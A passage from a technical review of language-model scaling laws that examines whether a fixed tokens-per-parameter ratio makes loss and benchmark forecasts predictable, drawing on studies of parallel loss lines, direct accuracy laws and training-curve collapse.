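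This experiment is only indirect evidence about ladders with one ratio. The first set had 12 ratios, all much lower than those in common use. In a preliminary test with ratios from 10 to 15, the grid did better in 63% of the comparisons, too few to rule out chance. In published runs from other groups, equal-sized samples of the two designs did about equally well overall. The algebra is stronger evidence that one ratio cannot identify both terms. It is still unknown how much a narrow range of ratios harms forecasts for models with billions of parameters.

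### Fewer constants, or a second ratio

A developer who has already chosen a ratio for the large run may not need to separate the terms. The power law at a fixed ratio has three constants to fit, against five in the two-variable formula, so it needs fewer runs. This helps because ladders are often small. Most of the studies in *(Mis)Fitting* that reported the number of data points behind a fit used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four. Kricheli and colleagues cite the example of Cerebras-GPT, a family of models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters trained at 20 tokens per parameter. Its developers fitted only a law relating loss to compute, which is all that such runs can support. Videau and colleagues note in *Skaling* that a law of this kind is tailored to one recipe.

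Fitting model size and data as separate variables can make forecasts unreliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the standard fitting procedure to four published ladders, then searched for other sets of constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 20 tokens per parameter and 300 times the largest training compute, forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the difference came from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the best possible. But on an artificial ladder, the forecasts from two fits within 1% of the best error still differed by a factor of 75.

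A law with one variable can have the same problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei show a one-variable example in which the acceptable curves also spread apart as they extend beyond the data, though the example uses a looser standard for acceptable curves. Fewer constants remove the confusion between the model and data terms, but a change in the floor can still offset a change in the slope. *(Mis)Fitting* found no consensus on how far beyond its data a scaling law can be trusted.

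A forecaster who wants to make predictions at other ratios can get the missing information from a few extra runs. In the second table above, one run at 400 tokens per parameter would be enough to distinguish the two laws. Kricheli and colleagues recommend using two widely separated ratios, such as 20 runs split equally between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, with model sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale at each ratio.

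The extra runs can use little compute, because compute at a given ratio is 6rN², which is proportional to the square of model size. Gadre and colleagues fitted their law for loss to five runs. Four used different model sizes at 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth used the smallest of those sizes, 11 million parameters including embeddings, at 320 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, the fifth run accounted for about 1% of the compute used for the fit. This one run was enough to estimate a and b separately because they had assumed equal exponents, which leaves four constants to fit instead of five.

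## Tests on grids of trained models: loss and benchmark scores

The algebra predicts parallel straight lines, one for each ratio, and Gadre and colleagues tested this prediction in 2024 with real training runs.

### Choosing the small models

Gadre and colleagues first needed small models that were about equally well designed. They trained 435 candidates with 10 million to 500 million parameters (including embeddings), all on about 20 tokens per parameter. The candidates covered 130 combinations of width, depth and number of attention heads. They also differed in batch size, the amount of text processed per weight update, and in warm-up, the number of steps over which the learning rate rises to its full value.

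The team then kept only the models with the lowest loss for their compute. These did not form a smooth curve, because models trained with 5.2 × 10¹⁶ to 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs had lower losses than the trend through the others. Gadre and colleagues suspect that restricting batch sizes to powers of two caused this, since the models in this range had taken more update steps than neighbouring models. They excluded the range and picked four models, with 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters. The trend through these four closely matched the trend through the remaining models and also predicted the losses of separately tuned models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

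This bump is evidence that a fixed ratio is not enough to give a smooth law. All the models had the same number of tokens per parameter, but some other setting, probably the number of update steps, moved part of the family off the line. The line at 20 tokens per parameter is also smooth partly because the team chose the four models that lay on it. The lines at other ratios are better evidence because the team did not tune further for them.

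### Parallel lines from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter

The main experiment used three collections of web text: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. On each one, Gadre and colleagues trained the four small models at eight ratios, doubling from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They skipped one run, the 411-million-parameter model at a ratio of 640 on C4, because it needed more than C4's 138 billion tokens and they did not want to repeat text. They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each collection at a ratio of 20 and at the highest ratio the collection allowed, which was 80 for C4, 640 for RedPajama and 320 for RefinedWeb. Finally, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each collection at a ratio of 20, for a total of 104 models.

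Every model's loss was measured on the same held-out C4 text. For each ratio from 20 to 640, the reducible losses lay close to a straight line. More over-training raised the line but hardly changed its slope, as the formula with equal exponents predicts.

The law they fitted for models trained on RedPajama is

L = 1.84 + (212 × r^0.136 + 367 × r^(−0.136)) × C^(−0.136)

The exponent was 0.121 for C4 and 0.127 for RefinedWeb, so the slope depends somewhat on the training text. Under the formula, going from 20 to 80 tokens per parameter with the same compute raises the reducible loss by 4%, and going from 20 to 640 raises it by 18%.

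### Forecasts from five small runs

The constants come from the five small runs described above, four at a ratio of 20 and one at 320. Together these runs used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or about 100 hours on one A100, a data-centre chip. Gadre and colleagues used the fitted law to forecast two much larger RedPajama runs:

- A model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, which used about 300 times as much compute as the five runs together and had twice the highest ratio among them.
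- A model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, which used about 240 times as much compute and had a ratio of 20.

Both forecasts of the loss on C4 text were within 0.7%.

Stating the error as a percentage of the total loss makes a forecast look more accurate than it is, because much of the total is irreducible. The law predicts about 2.5 nats for both losses, of which 1.84 are irreducible. An error of 0.7% is nearly 0.02 nats, or just under 3% of the reducible loss. Training compute would have to change by about a fifth to move the loss by that much. This is still a small error for such a long extrapolation.

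For the same compute, the loss line for 20 tokens per parameter is about 0.1 nats lower than the line for 640. A forecaster who ignored the ratio and extended only the lower line would have predicted a loss about 4% too low for the over-trained run.

### Where the loss forecasts failed

The forecast's accuracy depended on the text used to measure the loss. When Gadre and colleagues evaluated the same over-trained model on held-out RedPajama text instead of C4, the error rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. The model's loss was lower than forecast. They suggest that training on 900 billion tokens from a collection makes it more likely that the training data included near-copies of the test passages.

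Forecasts also failed for some kinds of text that were rare in the training data. C4 is filtered to keep only English, so it contains little computer code. For models trained on it, the forecast error on 100 programming languages was often high, especially for larger models with more over-training. The error was high in the same way on Penn Treebank, an old test set in which a placeholder replaces uncommon words. But forecasts for German text stayed within 7.6%, although the training data contained little German. Rarity in the training data therefore doesn't fully explain the failures, and Gadre and colleagues leave the question open.

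At 5 tokens per parameter, the runs did not follow the trend seen at higher ratios. The team had tuned the batch size and warm-up only at a ratio of 20, and they think retuning them at 5 might restore the trend. If so, the law holds across ratios only when these settings suit each ratio.

The fitted constants imply that the best ratio is about 3 for C4, 7 for RedPajama and 6 for RefinedWeb. In the actual runs, ratios from 10 to 80 were all close to the lowest loss for their compute, but 5 was already too low. None of the five runs used in the fit had a ratio below 20, so the implied best ratios are extrapolations. Forecasts for large runs at 20 and 640 were still accurate, so a law can predict losses well at the ratios a developer uses and be wrong about the best ratio.

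### From loss to average benchmark scores

People usually compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, so Gadre and colleagues also tried to forecast those. They started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 percentage points above chance. When they plotted the average error rate on these tasks against the loss, the points followed a curve of the form

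error rate = m − n × e^(−sL)

with fitted constants m, n and s. For RedPajama the constants are 0.857, 2.21 and 0.715. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to 49% wrong answers and a loss of 2.4 to 46%. A forecast takes two steps: the scaling law predicts the loss from compute and ratio, and this curve converts the loss into an error rate.

The second step needed a larger model, so the team added the run with 1.4 billion parameters at a ratio of 20. This raised the compute for the fit to 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about a twentieth of what the 6.9-billion-parameter model used. They forecast the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate on RedPajama to within 0.05%. The forecast for the over-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters was off by 3.6%.

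The 0.05% error was probably partly luck. A 0.7% error in the loss shifts the predicted average score by about half a percentage point, or 1% of the error rate, so other errors must have partly cancelled it. The forecast errors for the other two collections, 0.14% and 2.94%, are a fairer indication of the method's accuracy.

Single tasks were much harder to predict. The table gives the relative errors, in percent, for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, with and without the 1.4-billion-parameter run in the fit. ARC-Easy and OpenBook QA are sets of science questions. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it must choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

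| Training text | 1.4-billion run | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBook QA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | included | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 | 0.14 |
| C4 | left out | 0.9 | 2.0 | 96.2 | 61.8 | 0.42 |
| RedPajama | included | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 | 0.05 |
| RedPajama | left out | 8.1 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 31.0 | 10.64 |
| RefinedWeb | included | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 | 2.94 |
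| RefinedWeb | left out | 15.4 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 15.79 |

Adding the larger run improved all three averages but made 8 of the 12 single-task forecasts worse. An extra run should not do that if the formula fits each task, so a single curve in the loss probably has the wrong shape for some tasks. Averaging hides these errors when some forecasts are too high and others too low.

The average is still useful for choosing between planned models. For the nine largest models in the testbed, the rank correlation between forecast and actual error rates was 0.88, where 1 would mean the same order. The accuracy of the forecasts also did not depend much on the choice of tasks. When the average covered all 46 tasks, its forecast for the 6.9-billion-parameter models was still off by less than 3%.

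### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried to predict the score on each benchmark without using the loss as an intermediate step. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports 130 experiments with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. The main training mixture was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The experiments used five ratios of tokens to parameters, up to 160, and concentrated on a ratio of 20.

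At that fixed ratio, they found that accuracy Q follows the law

−log Q = A ÷ C^α

with two constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The logarithm is what makes this work. On several benchmarks, accuracy rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it nears 100%. A plain power law in accuracy cannot produce this S-shape, but a power law in −log Q can. Suppose that each hundredfold increase in compute halves −log Q, from 2.4 to 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15. Accuracy then goes from 9% to 30%, 55%, 74% and 86%, so the gains are 21, 25, 19 and 12 percentage points. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI used a similar law for the average log pass rate when it forecast GPT-4's results on programming problems.

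Multiple-choice benchmarks need a correction, because a model that guesses still gets some answers right and its accuracy never falls to zero as the formula assumes. The corrected accuracy is

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) ÷ (1 − Q_random)

If each question has four options, the chance level is 25%, and a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly has a corrected accuracy of (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60. A model at chance scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Krajewski and colleagues estimated the chance level for each benchmark by averaging the scores of ten tiny models trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs. When fitting the law, they left out runs that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance, because those runs gave noisy results.

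Krajewski and colleagues' law has no floor, so it implies that enough compute would bring accuracy to 100%. Gadre and colleagues' curve implies that the average error rate cannot fall below about 26%, because the loss cannot fall below 1.84 nats in their RedPajama fit. Neither limit is well tested, since both lie far beyond the runs. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that some benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous answers, and they give a version of their law with an accuracy ceiling below 100%.

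The law was tested by fitting it to runs with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicting the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. It was compared with a more flexible curve that has six constants and a slope that can change once. The table gives the relative errors in accuracy, in percent.

| Benchmark | Subject | Power law, two constants | Flexible curve, six constants |
|---|---|---|---|
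| LBPP | programming | 13.43 | 6.70 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 9.67 | 13.90 |
| WebQS | factual questions | 7.28 | 1.46 |
| TriviaQA | factual questions | 6.17 | 10.13 |
| HumanEval | programming | 5.11 | 8.29 |
| HellaSwag | plausible continuations | 3.74 | 2.15 |
| LAMBADA | last word of a passage | 3.45 | 0.58 |
| ARC-Easy | science questions | 2.37 | 7.00 |
| PIQA | everyday physics | 1.86 | 1.06 |
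| Winogrande | resolving pronouns | 1.64 | 4.93 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder science questions | 1.30 | 2.86 |
| SciQ | science questions | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average | | 4.72 | 4.96 |

Each method did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the small difference between the averages is weak evidence for the power law. A stronger argument is that the power law did about as well with two constants as the other method did with six. The 13% error on LBPP, one of the worst in relative terms, is only 1.5 percentage points because the models solved about 11% of the problems. The largest error in percentage points was 5.6, on GSM8K.

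These forecasts for single tasks look much better than those of Gadre and colleagues, but the two tests are not equally hard. The largest runs in Krajewski and colleagues' fit used about as much compute as the 6.9-billion-parameter model whose performance Gadre and colleagues predicted. Krajewski and colleagues also used many more runs and extrapolated less far, to 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in their fit. The same error in percentage points is also a smaller fraction of a high accuracy than of a low error rate. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, an error of 3 points is about 4% of its accuracy but 15% of its error rate.

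The distance of the extrapolation also seems to matter in other work. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a law for GSM8K that relates the negative logarithm of the pass rate to parameters and tokens. In a test of predicting the model trained with the most compute, the fitted constants were unstable until the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of that model's compute. Krajewski and colleagues likewise found that forecasts were unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which differed by task.

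They repeated the fixed-ratio experiment on C4, with 44 compute budgets up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The law fitted well on the eight benchmarks where the models scored more than 10 points above chance. A fixed ratio makes a score predictable only if the training data covers the skill being tested, and on code and mathematics the models stayed at chance level because C4 contains little of either.

### Direct and two-stage forecasts

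Many earlier forecasts of benchmark scores, including Gadre and colleagues', first predict an intermediate quantity. Krajewski and colleagues tested two versions of this approach. Both predict the model's negative log-likelihood on correct answers and then convert it into accuracy, one with a straight line and the other with an S-shaped curve. Their average errors were 6.7% and 6.4%, compared with 2.0% for the direct power law and 2.7% for the flexible curve.

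The direct law's average error is 2.0% in this test but 4.72% in the main test, so the two averages probably cover different benchmarks. Methods can therefore be meaningfully compared only within each test, and there the direct law has a much lower error.

The reason is less clear. Krajewski and colleagues argue that errors in the first stage grow in the second, and that the two-stage methods often fitted the training runs better but extrapolated worse. On average, however, the two-stage methods fitted those runs worse, explaining 94% and 97% of the variation, compared with about 99% for both direct methods. The curves used for the two stages may simply have matched the data poorly, in which case better curves might close some of the gap.

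### Accuracy at several ratios

Krajewski and colleagues then dropped the requirement of a fixed ratio and fitted

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues with −log Q in place of the loss and no floor. If the exponents are equal, it reduces to a power law in compute at any fixed ratio, by the same algebra as for the loss. The fit excluded all runs above 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and all runs at 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio available. The average error was 4.05% on the runs in the fit and 6.42% on the held-out runs.

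The two tests held out different runs, and the second required the law to extrapolate to a new ratio as well as to more compute, so the difference between 4.72% and 6.42% does not isolate the effect of letting the ratio vary. The second test shows that accuracy remains fairly predictable when the ratio changes, if the formula accounts for the change.

### What "key" would require

In *From Bytes to Ideas*, Videau and colleagues base their claim that a constant data-to-model ratio is "key" on the work of Gadre and colleagues. That work only partly supports the claim. Gadre and colleagues found a clean power law at most fixed ratios, but they could also make good forecasts across ratios, as could Krajewski and colleagues.

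Neither team compared a ladder of models trained at one ratio with a ladder whose ratio drifts as the models grow, so the evidence doesn't establish that a fixed ratio is "key". A direct test would spend the same compute on both kinds of ladder. For example, one could stay at 20 tokens per parameter while the other falls from 320 to 20. Fitting the same kind of law to each would then show which better predicts a large run at 20 tokens per parameter.

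Two studies from 2026 come closer to a direct test. In *Skaling*, Videau and colleagues took a public grid of 404 runs, with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and sorted runs into 14 groups by their ratio of tokens to parameters. They held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, 112 in total. They then fitted a separate power law in compute to each group's remaining runs and compared its forecasts with those of laws fitted once to the remaining runs of all groups. The table gives the average errors in the loss, in percent. The "additive" law is the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, and the "coupled" law raises the sum of that formula's two terms to a fitted power.

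| Tokens per parameter | Separate law for each ratio | Additive law, all ratios | Coupled law, all ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 7 | 1.32 | 1.52 | 0.45 |
| 10 to 40 | 0.77 | 3.47 | 0.88 |
| 56 to 158 | 0.86 | 1.94 | 0.42 |
| All | 0.99 | 2.34 | 0.60 |

The separate laws did better than the additive law in every range, and much better near the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They did only slightly better than the coupled law at ratios between 10 and 40, by less than the variation between groups, and clearly worse at higher and lower ratios.

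The likely explanation is that a law fitted at one ratio does not have to describe how model size and data combine, so it avoids errors in describing that relationship. When the formula is accurate, runs at other ratios add useful information instead of error. But the comparison is not quite even, because the laws fitted across all ratios used about 14 times as many runs as each law fitted at a single ratio.

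The same paper also tests almost the opposite of a fixed ratio. Videau and colleagues fitted their laws only to the low-compute edges of a grid, which consist of small models trained for various lengths and models of various sizes trained briefly. The ratios in these runs range from far below 20 to far above it. On the team's own grid, the runs used 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in total. The coupled law predicted three runs of about 10²² FLOPs each, with 5.8 billion to 10.8 billion parameters, with an average error of 1.15%, compared with 14.6% for the additive law. Scaling can therefore be predictable even when ratios vary widely, but accuracy then depends heavily on the choice of formula.

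The other study is the comparison by Kricheli and colleagues described above, in which laws fitted to a grid usually predicted held-out runs better than laws fitted to 12 low ratios. The laws for the 12 ratios fit their own runs more closely, explaining 98.5% of the variation in loss, compared with 95.3% for the grid. On held-out runs, they explained 83.7%, compared with 93.2% for the grid. A narrow band of ratios is easier to fit closely, so runs can look smooth on a plot without being a good basis for predictions outside that band.

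Kricheli and colleagues also cite a case in which a fixed ratio was not enough. DataDecide, a project on choosing training data with small experiments, fitted eight kinds of scaling law to models trained at 100 tokens per parameter. None beat the simple method of comparing the data sets at a single model size.

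## Tests on whole training curves

The tests described so far used only the loss at the end of each run. Since 2025, several teams have compared whole training curves, which record the loss at every step, across model sizes. Under the right conditions the curves collapse, meaning they lie on top of one another once each is rescaled by its own length and final loss.

### How to rescale a training curve

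Raw curves from different models are hard to compare, because a larger model usually trains for longer and ends at a lower loss. To remove these differences, researchers plot the loss against x, the fraction of training completed. They then subtract an offset, usually the irreducible loss E, and divide by the value at the end of the run:

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) ÷ (L(1) − E)

Every rescaled curve ends at 1. Suppose E is 1.7. A small model has a loss of 2.9 halfway through training and 2.7 at the end, so its rescaled loss at halfway is (2.9 − 1.7) ÷ (2.7 − 1.7) = 1.2. A large model's loss falls from 2.3 at halfway to 2.2 at the end, which also gives 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. The curves collapse if they agree like this throughout training.

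The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts collapse for models trained at a constant learning rate, because every point on such a curve is also the end of a shorter run. After a fraction x of training, the model has seen xD tokens, and its reducible loss is A/N^α + B/(xD)^β. If the exponents are equal and D = rN, both terms contain N^(−α), which cancels in the division:

ℓ(x) = (A + B × (xr)^(−α)) ÷ (A + B × r^(−α))

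The curve depends on the ratio r but not on the model size N, so models of any size follow the same curve if they are trained at the same ratio, and each ratio has its own curve. If the exponents α and β differ, N cancels only when data grows as N^(α/β), which keeps each run at a fixed multiple of the compute-optimal ratio.

### Agreement closer than repeat runs

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, tested this on transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters, including embeddings. The models learned to predict the next pixel in small greyscale images or the next character in records of chess games. They all had three layers and differed only in width.

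The team trained each model for its estimated compute-optimal length. To find that length, they trained every model size at a constant learning rate with five random seeds, found the size with the lowest average loss at each compute budget, and fitted a power law to the results. For chess, the optimal number of tokens grew as the number of parameters to the power 1.02. Over an eightfold range of model sizes, that raises the number of tokens per parameter by only 4%, so the ratio was nearly fixed.

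The team also trained the chess models with an exponent of 1.2, which made the ratio about 50% higher for the largest model than for the smallest. The final losses still followed a scaling law that was only slightly worse, but the curves no longer collapsed. Whole curves are therefore a more sensitive test for a drifting ratio than final losses.

To judge how close the agreement was, Qiu and colleagues compared the spread between model sizes with the spread between repeat runs of one model that used different random seeds. With a constant learning rate, the two were about equal. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves of different sizes agreed more closely than repeat runs did, in some cases for the whole second half of training. The team calls this "supercollapse".

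The comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because the curves of different sizes were each divided by their own final loss and the repeat runs were not. If chance leaves a run's reducible loss 1% too high late in training, the loss will probably also end about 1% too high, so the division cancels the error. A decaying learning rate helps because small steps add little new noise near the end. The result is still good evidence that size has very little effect on the shape of the curve, because any large effect would remain after the division.

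### What the AdamW timescale does

Those experiments used small models and no weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested larger models with more typical settings. The team works at Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, and used AdamW, a standard algorithm for updating a model's weights. It found that curves from different sizes agree when three things match: the number of tokens per parameter, the shape of the learning-rate schedule, and the AdamW timescale

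τ = batch size ÷ (learning rate × weight decay × training tokens)

with the batch size in tokens and the learning rate at its peak.

The timescale τ measures how long an update keeps affecting the weights, as a fraction of the training run. At each step, AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, then adds a new update. Old updates therefore fade gradually, and the weights are roughly a moving average of recent updates. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by one ten-thousandth, so updates fade over about 10,000 steps. In a run of 40,000 steps, τ is 0.25. This description is simplified, since each update also depends on the weights at the time, but it predicts the experimental results well.

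A larger τ averages over more updates, which leaves less noise in the weights but slows early progress because the random starting weights keep their influence for longer. When the learning rate decays to zero, the average covers more updates towards the end of training. Runs with a small τ then lose much of their noise, so their curves drop steeply.

Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size one at a time in 610-million-parameter models trained at 80 tokens per parameter. Whichever setting they changed, runs with the same τ had curves of nearly the same shape. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested finished models on their own training data, in the order they had seen it. The resulting curves also depended mainly on τ, and had similar shapes across model sizes at 20 tokens per parameter and a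 τ of about 0.3.

### How the ratio changes the curve and the best timescale

At the same τ, a higher ratio makes the rescaled curve fall earlier and then stay flat for longer. The formula for a constant learning rate explains why. The table gives the reducible loss as a multiple of its final value. It uses an exponent of 0.35 and a compute-optimal ratio of 20, the values Bergsma and colleagues adopt.

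| Tokens per parameter | After 10% of training | After 25% | After 50% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.62 | 1.31 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 80 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 320 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1 |

A tenth of the way through the run at 320 tokens per parameter, the model has already trained on 32 tokens per parameter, more than in the whole run at 20. Most of its remaining reducible loss comes from its limited size, which further training cannot change. A decaying learning rate changes the shapes of the loss curves, but Qiu and colleagues' analysis suggests that it changes them in the same way at every model size.

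The ratio also affects which τ gives the lowest loss. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models at 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. They found that the best τ falls roughly as the inverse square root of the ratio, so quadrupling the ratio roughly halves the best τ. This law also predicted the best τ for four larger settings left out of the fit. Training one of these, a model with 3.3 billion parameters at 30 tokens per parameter, takes about 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest run in the fit.

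Earlier work on image models, which see the same data many times, recommended a constant τ. A likely reason for the difference is that a longer run has more updates to average. If a model of a given size gets four times as much data, halving τ still doubles the number of tokens over which its weights are averaged. The longer average can smooth out more noise, while the smaller τ removes the influence of a larger share of the early updates, which were computed when the model was much less accurate.

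### Larger models, with and without a fixed ratio

Bergsma and colleagues compared models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, including embeddings, all trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The largest took about 1,000 times as much compute to train as the smallest. The training curves roughly collapsed onto a single curve when τ was about the same across sizes.

The team then trained Celerity, a family of models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, including embeddings. It trained all five sizes at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter and used the law from *Power Lines* to set τ for each ratio. The three groups collapsed to different degrees:

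- At 80 tokens per parameter, the curves agreed closely. The loss on held-out text also collapsed, apart from the first few measurements.
- At 20, the curves differed slightly early in training. The team attributes this to the warm-up, which lasted for 375 million tokens at every size. That is 7% of the smallest model's run but only 0.5% of the largest model's, so the schedules did not quite match.
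- At 234, the larger models' curves drifted apart from the others late in training. Their loss on the training text fell faster than expected, while their loss on held-out text stayed on course.

The drift at 234 shows that training loss can improve without a matching improvement on new text. Extrapolating from the training curves alone would have overestimated how well the larger models perform on new text.

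Celerity's ratio is constant only if embeddings count as parameters. The published dimensions imply that the two embedding tables hold about 61% of the smallest model's parameters and 14% of the largest model's. Without embeddings, the models trained at 80 tokens per parameter range from about 204 tokens per parameter at the smallest size to 92 at the largest. Their curves still agreed closely, so this comparison may not be sensitive enough to show which parameter count matters.

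One reason may be the choice of offset. Qiu and colleagues got the best collapse by subtracting the irreducible loss, E, as the theory requires, whereas Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment by subtracting nothing and dividing by the total loss. Dividing by the total makes differences between curves look smaller, as it does with forecast errors. The better alignment without subtraction also conflicts with the simple theory, in which curves that match after subtraction should differ without it. Suppose that E is 1.8 and two models end with reducible losses of 0.9 and 0.45. If both curves are at 1.62 times their final value after subtraction, they are at 1.21 and 1.12 times their final value without it. Bergsma and colleagues leave explaining the discrepancy to future work.

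Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, is the paper's example of curves that do not collapse. All four sizes trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the ratio fell from about 286 tokens per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model to 29 for the 70-billion-parameter one. τ also differed, at 0.07 for the two smaller models and 0.13 for the two larger ones, so comparing all four does not isolate the effect of the ratio. But even among models with the same τ, the curve for the higher ratio fell earlier and flattened for longer.

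### Finding faults and choosing settings during a run

A small model's curve can serve as a reference for a large run still in progress. The large run's final loss is not yet known, so Bergsma and colleagues choose the divisor that best aligns the partial curve with the reference. This divisor is also a forecast of the final loss.

The reference helped the team find a fault in its first attempt to train the 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model at 234 tokens per parameter. The training loss visibly rose only after 90% of the run. By comparing the curve with that of the 500-million-parameter model, the team saw that it had started to drift at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of hardware. Further tests traced the drift to the code that computed the loss, which had a numerical error only at certain batch sizes per device. After the team fixed the code and restarted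 from an earlier point, the curve followed the reference closely.

It seems the team did not work out when the fault began until after the loss had risen. An automatic comparison during training could have detected the problem 127 billion tokens earlier, which is about 30% of the run.

The same method can shorten the search for good settings. The team tried several values of weight decay on large models, stopped each run early, and chose the value with the lowest predicted final loss. Because changing the weight decay changes τ, each candidate needed its own reference curve. The team computed these curves from τ and the data-to-model ratio, using a formula fitted to models with 111 million parameters.

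For a model with 1.7 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, the method found a nearly optimal value after 30% of training. Choosing the run with the lowest current loss did much worse. For a model with 3.3 billion parameters at 30 tokens per parameter, the forecasts worked after 10% of training, but so did the simpler rule. The second test is therefore weaker evidence for the method. Forecasts were poor for one run with a very large batch size, whose curve was too noisy to align.

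These forecasts used one formula for several ratios. A fixed ratio is needed for curves to collapse, but not for curves to be predictable.

### Replication in 2026

*Universal scaling law* combines collapse with the power law for final losses to forecast a larger model's whole training curve. The team at Meta fitted the method to mixture-of-experts models with 1.18 billion to 4.16 billion parameters, trained at 20 tokens per parameter, then predicted the curve of a 7-billion-parameter model. The forecast stayed within 0.5% of the actual loss throughout, with an average error of 0.16%.

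The method skips the first steps of training (372 here) and fits the offset to the curves instead of setting it to the irreducible loss. With neither change, the average error was 1.06%. With the fitted offset alone, it was 0.71%, so most of the improvement came from skipping the early steps. Most of the team's experiments used Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW, which suggests that collapse does not depend on one optimizer.

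The largest test used published curves from MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active for each token. Microsoft trained it and a ladder of smaller models at 625 tokens per active parameter. The Meta team combined Microsoft's power law for final losses with a curve shape fitted to the ladder and to three early checkpoints of the large model. The forecast extrapolated about 130-fold in compute and came within 0.3% of the final loss, an error of about 2% of the reducible loss under Microsoft's power law. This accuracy is impressive at such a scale, but the team made the forecast after the run had finished.

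Results for small models were less precise. The team recommends models with at least 2 billion parameters at a ratio of 20, or 1 billion at a ratio of 100. It also analysed DataDecide's models, which have 10 million to 1 billion parameters and a ratio of 100. For one training collection, the average error on 11 test sets ranged from 0.3% to 1.3%, and the worst errors from 3.5% to 6.9%. These are errors in fitting the curves, not in predicting new ones.

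For mixture-of-experts models, the number of experts also matters. Bergsma and colleagues varied it from 1 to 32 without changing the amount of training data, and the curves agreed only loosely. Each expert saw fewer tokens as the number of experts grew, so the effective ratio fell from 20 to less than 1, and the curves shifted in the direction expected from a falling ratio. The Meta team held the number of experts constant across model sizes and got a much closer collapse.

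### Settings that carry over between sizes

A fixed ratio helps partly because good training settings carry over from small models to large ones. *Power Lines* reports that the best τ depends on the ratio but not on model size, so a developer who holds the ratio fixed can tune τ once on a small model and use it for the whole ladder. If the ratio changes but τ isn't retuned, some models will train with worse settings than others, which pushes their losses off the line.

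A fixed ratio does not help if the settings scale badly. Qiu and colleagues showed this with simple networks trained on an artificial regression task. They normally scaled the learning rate with width according to μP, a set of rules that lets settings tuned on a narrow network work for a wide one. When they used the same learning rate at every width instead, the curves no longer collapsed. Even small networks with almost identical final losses had curves that did not match, so the problem was visible in the whole curves before it was visible in the final losses.

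The final losses can also become less regular when the scaling method ignores depth. Celerity's models differ in both width and depth, but μP accounts only for changes in width. When Bergsma and colleagues scaled the settings with μP, the final losses did not fit a power law well. With CompleteP, which accounts for both, the losses lay close to the fitted line and fell faster as compute grew.

Bergsma and colleagues describe collapse as a sign of compute-efficient training, but it can also occur with poor settings. *Universal scaling law* tested four pairs of learning rate and weight decay at 20 tokens per parameter and scaled each pair by the same rule as the runs grew longer. The curves collapsed for all four pairs, including those with a higher loss than necessary. The mismatch between curves was smallest for the best pair and about 14 times larger for the worst-matched one. A close collapse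 is therefore some evidence of good settings, but comparing losses is a more direct test.

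## Which ratio to hold, and whether the best one stays constant

Two claims about a constant data-to-model ratio are easily confused: that models trained at the same ratio fall on a predictable curve, and that one ratio is the best use of compute at every scale. Neither implies the other. A ladder trained at 200 tokens per parameter can be highly predictable even though every model in it uses more compute than necessary to reach its loss. If the best ratio drifts as compute grows, models that follow it still lie on a power law, by the algebra given earlier, even though their ratios differ.

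### How the best model size grows with compute

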